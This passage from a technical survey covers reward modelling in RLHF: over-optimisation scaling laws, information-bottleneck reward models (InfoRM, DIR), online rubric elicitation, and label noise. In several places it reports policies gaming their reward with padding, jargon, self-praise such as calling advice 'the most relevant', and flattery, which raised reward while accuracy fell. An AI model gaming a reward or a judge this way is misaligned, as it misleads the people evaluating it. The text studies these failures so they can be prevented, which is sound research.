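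Not every imperfect reward does this damage. If the summary had kept only f₂, training would have led to (0,10), the best response. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which adding the same constant to every true score makes the numbers wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged. Rough weights can also be enough, since any reward here that gives f₂ more weight than f₁ leads to the best response. But a reward of f₁ + 0.9f₂ leads to (10,0), the same result as omitting accuracy from the summary altogether.

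*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The decline began early in the 476 training steps. On a smaller test of 84 examples, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45.

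### How much training a reward can support

Stiennon and colleagues had observed over-optimisation with human judges in 2020. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it more systematically in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). Human judgments are expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of the annotators. The researchers trained other reward models on its labels, optimised against them, and checked what happened to the gold score. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, the gain in the gold score followed

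gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts that larger reward models led to higher gold scores, while the size of the policy made little difference. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a law. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Picking the best of n draws gains about σ√(2 log n). M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the data cannot support a bigger gain than picking the best of those. A limit of K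 on the KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way. Together, these limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound holds however the developer uses the comparisons, so within this model no summary can exceed it. If p is 1%, a million comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.45σ, and 100,000 allow at most 3.90σ. Discarding nine tenths of the data lowers the maximum gain by only about 12%, which may help explain why small subsets work so well. But the useful amount of KL divergence also falls, from 9.9 to 7.6, so a developer who keeps less data should stop optimising sooner.

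Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained reward model, they found the N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N reached its highest gold score. With the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, so the results are better evidence of strongly diminishing returns than of the exact formula. Finding each peak required gold scores for every response, which a developer would not have. The researchers also did not use human labels or train a policy.

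Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and similar methods, which do not use a separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that, with these methods, a policy with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

### Discarding information on purpose

Some researchers make the reward model discard information so that a policy has fewer irrelevant features to exploit. *InfoRM* (2024) does this with an information bottleneck, which limits how much a network can carry forward from its input. The method looks for an internal description S of the responses X that maximises

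I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

Y is the recorded preference. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours descriptions that help predict the choice. The second penalises whatever else the description contains about the text, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing these quantities exactly is impractical, so the method uses an approximation. For each number in the description, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, then adds random noise of that size. Training charges the network a cost for each number, multiplied by β:

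½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

A number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 incur a penalty of 2.3. The network therefore keeps a detail only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared InfoRM with ordinary training on four language models. The two did about equally well on held-out comparisons from the training datasets. On four other benchmarks, InfoRM was more accurate in all 16 cases, by two percentage points on average. The average gain was 3.5 points for Llama 2 but about 1.3 for the newer Qwen2.5. InfoRM policies also wrote shorter responses, which fits the rubric policy's better results under style control.

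GPT-4 then compared the trained policies. Against an opponent trained without a KL penalty, which made it easy to beat, the InfoRM policy with Llama 2 won 58.5% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, lost 13.9% and tied the rest. When the opponent had a KL penalty, InfoRM still did better on helpfulness prompts, but it lost more often than it won on harmlessness prompts for two of the four language models.

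To fix this, Miao and colleagues added a penalty for responses whose internal descriptions are unusual compared with those of the starting model's responses. They measured the difference with the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much responses normally vary in each direction. A change of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where responses normally vary by 0.1, and as 0.5 where they vary by 2. With this penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost on harmlessness prompts for all four language models.

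Such a penalty could limit the damage in the two-quality example, even though the reward ignores accuracy, because a clarity score of 10 would be far outside the usual range. It could also penalise a response that is unusual because it is very good. Miao and colleagues found that over-optimised responses had much larger distances than normal ones, but GPT-4 both identified those responses and judged the policies, and people might have labelled different responses as over-optimised.

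### What a bottleneck can miss

A bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the recorded choices, including biases. If annotators usually chose longer answers, length helps predict their choices and can survive the compression. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* therefore argues that general compression cannot guarantee that a bias is removed. Its method, DIR, instead penalises information about a bias the developer names, such as which response is longer.

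After PPO training, policies trained with InfoRM averaged 62.8% on nine benchmarks, the same as the baseline. Those trained with DIR averaged 66.2%, though about three quarters of that gain came from one benchmark, TriviaQA. InfoRM did help against artificial flattery. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to some responses in the training data, mostly preferred ones, and then to the worse responses in a test. In one typical setting, ordinary training reached 82.6% accuracy on this test, InfoRM 87.2% and DIR 88.6%.

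A bottleneck can also discard a quality that people care about. If clarity and accuracy rise and fall together in the training comparisons, accuracy adds nothing to predictions that already use clarity. Training then favors dropping accuracy from the bottleneck, which causes the failure in the two-quality example. Compression works best when the training data includes responses that are clear but wrong.

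Removing a bias by hand carries a similar risk. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and harm performance, because longer answers can contain more useful information. In the DIR experiments, a simple penalty on length lowered one policy's score on school maths problems from 83.9% to 76.0%, but raised another's from 74.8% to 77.2%. *One Bias After Another* proposes a better goal than ignoring length everywhere, which is to ensure that length never makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

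### Adding criteria during training

A fixed list of criteria can become outdated as the policy changes. For a question about detecting carbon dioxide, one rubric gave nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, and a response that added an irrelevant fact about solubility got the same score. Policies can also learn tricks that nobody thought to prohibit, such as calling their own advice "the most relevant", which can fool a judge.

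Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, developed OnlineRubrics to add new criteria during training. The method starts with a rubric that people wrote for each prompt and repeats four steps:

1. The current policy and a control model each write responses to the prompt. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
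2. A language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of responses and turns differences that the rubric does not cover into new criteria with weights.
3. A second prompt removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge checks each response against the old and new criteria, and the weighted results become the reward for the next update.

In the two-quality example, comparing a response at (10,0) with one at (5,5) would reveal the loss of accuracy, even though the rubric covered only clarity.

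Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in a policy update is at most the total weight of the omitted criteria times a factor that depends on the policy. The actual error can be much smaller. Omitting a criterion that every response meets doesn't affect the update. A rule against self-praise would therefore have made no difference at first, when no response praised itself, but it starts to matter once some of the policy's responses do.

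The table shows results in percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The policies in the last column were trained on science questions, and the others on general prompts. GPQA-Diamond is a test of difficult science questions.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
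| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The largest gain the paper reports over human-written rubrics is 8 percentage points, on AlpacaEval. After correction for answer length, the AlpacaEval gains were only 2.4 and 3.5 points, so longer answers may explain more than half of the improvement. Comparing responses in pairs worked better than drawing criteria from one response at a time.

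No person took part in the comparisons during training, so the new criteria reflect o3-mini's judgments. They did not seem to move the policy away from what people wanted, since scores on held-out, human-written rubrics rose from 61.0% to 63.2%. Developers could also collect new human comparisons as the policy changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

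### Random and systematic errors in labels

Reward models tolerate random errors fairly well, as Shen and colleagues found when they flipped labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar pattern with labels that also recorded the strength of each preference. When half of the training labels were arbitrary, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Small shifts in the recorded strength made little difference.

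Even a small share of bad labels can do serious damage if they all favour the same feature. In a test of DIR, researchers added pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, with the label favouring the formatted version. Pairs favouring bold text made up 0.7% of the training data, and pairs favouring lists made up 1.4%. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, when 50% would have been neutral. The model could learn nothing from these pairs except a preference for formatting.

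Deleting the pairs brought both preferences close to 50%, but it also lowered all four reported RewardBench scores by 3.7 to 7.6 points. The researchers conclude that deletion harms what the reward model learns. The drop is hard to explain because the deleted pairs contained no differences in content. Some of it may be variation between training runs.

Real labelling errors probably include both kinds. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and that training a policy can amplify the resulting errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) considers distracted annotators and people who deliberately alter labels, and uses the content of each pair to estimate the chance that its label is wrong.

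Some systematic errors are easier to handle. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, errors favouring whichever response comes first are equivalent to random errors in training, because developers can swap the order of the two responses. Swapping would not help with a preference for bold text, because the formatting moves with the response.

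Aouad and colleagues also repeated their experiment with simulated noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, and the gains still grew roughly like √(log M). The test concerned how the gains grew, not how large they were, so the noise may still have made them smaller. The noise followed the Bradley-Terry model, so it mostly changed labels where the two options were similar in quality and a wrong label does less harm.

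### Which summaries dilute errors

Averaging many judgments reduces the effect of random errors. One wrong result in 40 changes a response's win rate by only 2.5 percentage points. In a majority vote of five, one wrong vote changes the label only if the correct split would have been 3–2. One wrong vote always moves a soft label from the same five people by 20 percentage points, but it never reverses a 4–1 split.

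Labeling errors are less likely to average out in a profile based on ten choices or a rubric based on 70. Auto-Rubric also rewrites its criteria to match each recorded choice, so a single wrong label could produce a bad criterion that the judge applies to every prompt. Inverse Constitutional AI reduces this risk by testing each principle on many comparisons.

Selecting a subset can raise or lower the share of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a developer keeps the 100 pairs whose labels conflict most with an existing reward model's scores. If 30 of the wrong labels are among them, the error rate rises from 5% to 30%. Keeping the pairs in which the model scores the preferred response furthest above the rejected one would probably lower the error rate.

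Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, and a written summary may turn one into an explicit rule. This can spread the error to every prompt, but someone reading the summary can notice a rule like "prefer bold text". Missing rules are harder to notice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* mentions an incident in which corrupted labels led prompt optimisation to remove correct compliance rules.

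### When people's values change

Even an accurate summary can become outdated. The developer may later decide that some groups should have more influence, or an annotator may withdraw permission to use their choices. Users may also change their minds about what makes a good answer.

Suppose 70% of the annotators belong to a group that chooses response A 80% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that chooses A 20% of the time. The pooled share for A is

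0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

If the developer later wants both groups to count equally, the share choosing A should become 50%. But if both groups had chosen A 62% of the time, it should stay at 62%. The pooled figure is 62% in both cases, so the developer needs the original choices, or at least separate totals for each group. Distributional preference learning could suggest that people disagree about A, but it could not show which group prefers it.

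If the developer has kept each annotator's win counts separately, they can remove one person by subtracting that person's counts, which gives the same tally as if that person had never taken part. This is impossible if only the combined tally remains. In a neural reward model, one person's choices can affect all the weights, so the surest method is to retrain it without those choices. With written principles, the developer would have to repeat the search, since that person's choices may have suggested some principles and helped other principles pass the tests. In each case, a policy already trained on the old reward also needs retraining.

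Raw comparisons also let a developer correct labels and fit the reward again, as Movva and colleagues did for votes against refusals. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that contradicted a reward model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit summaries data. Policies trained on the resulting labels improved more than those trained on the original ones, winning 55.7% and 60.2% of comparisons with the starting model. The reversals therefore seem to have corrected more errors than they introduced, although the same rule would reverse the labels of people whose preferences really differ from the majority's.

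Old records can't show what people want now if their values have changed. If users have grown tired of emojis, refitting the reward to old comparisons will only reproduce their earlier taste. But a developer who has kept the prompts and responses can ask people to judge the same pairs again. If the comparisons are dated, the developer can also give recent choices more weight.

A written summary is much quicker to update than a list of scores. Someone can change "use emojis to sound friendly" to "avoid emojis" without collecting any data, whereas changing the scores would require working out which responses to adjust. But the edited principle reflects what its author decided, and the only way to find out whether users agree with it is to collect new comparisons.

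For these purposes, developers can store a random code for each person with the raw records instead of a name. The codes let them find and remove one person's choices, though the choices themselves may still reveal who made them.
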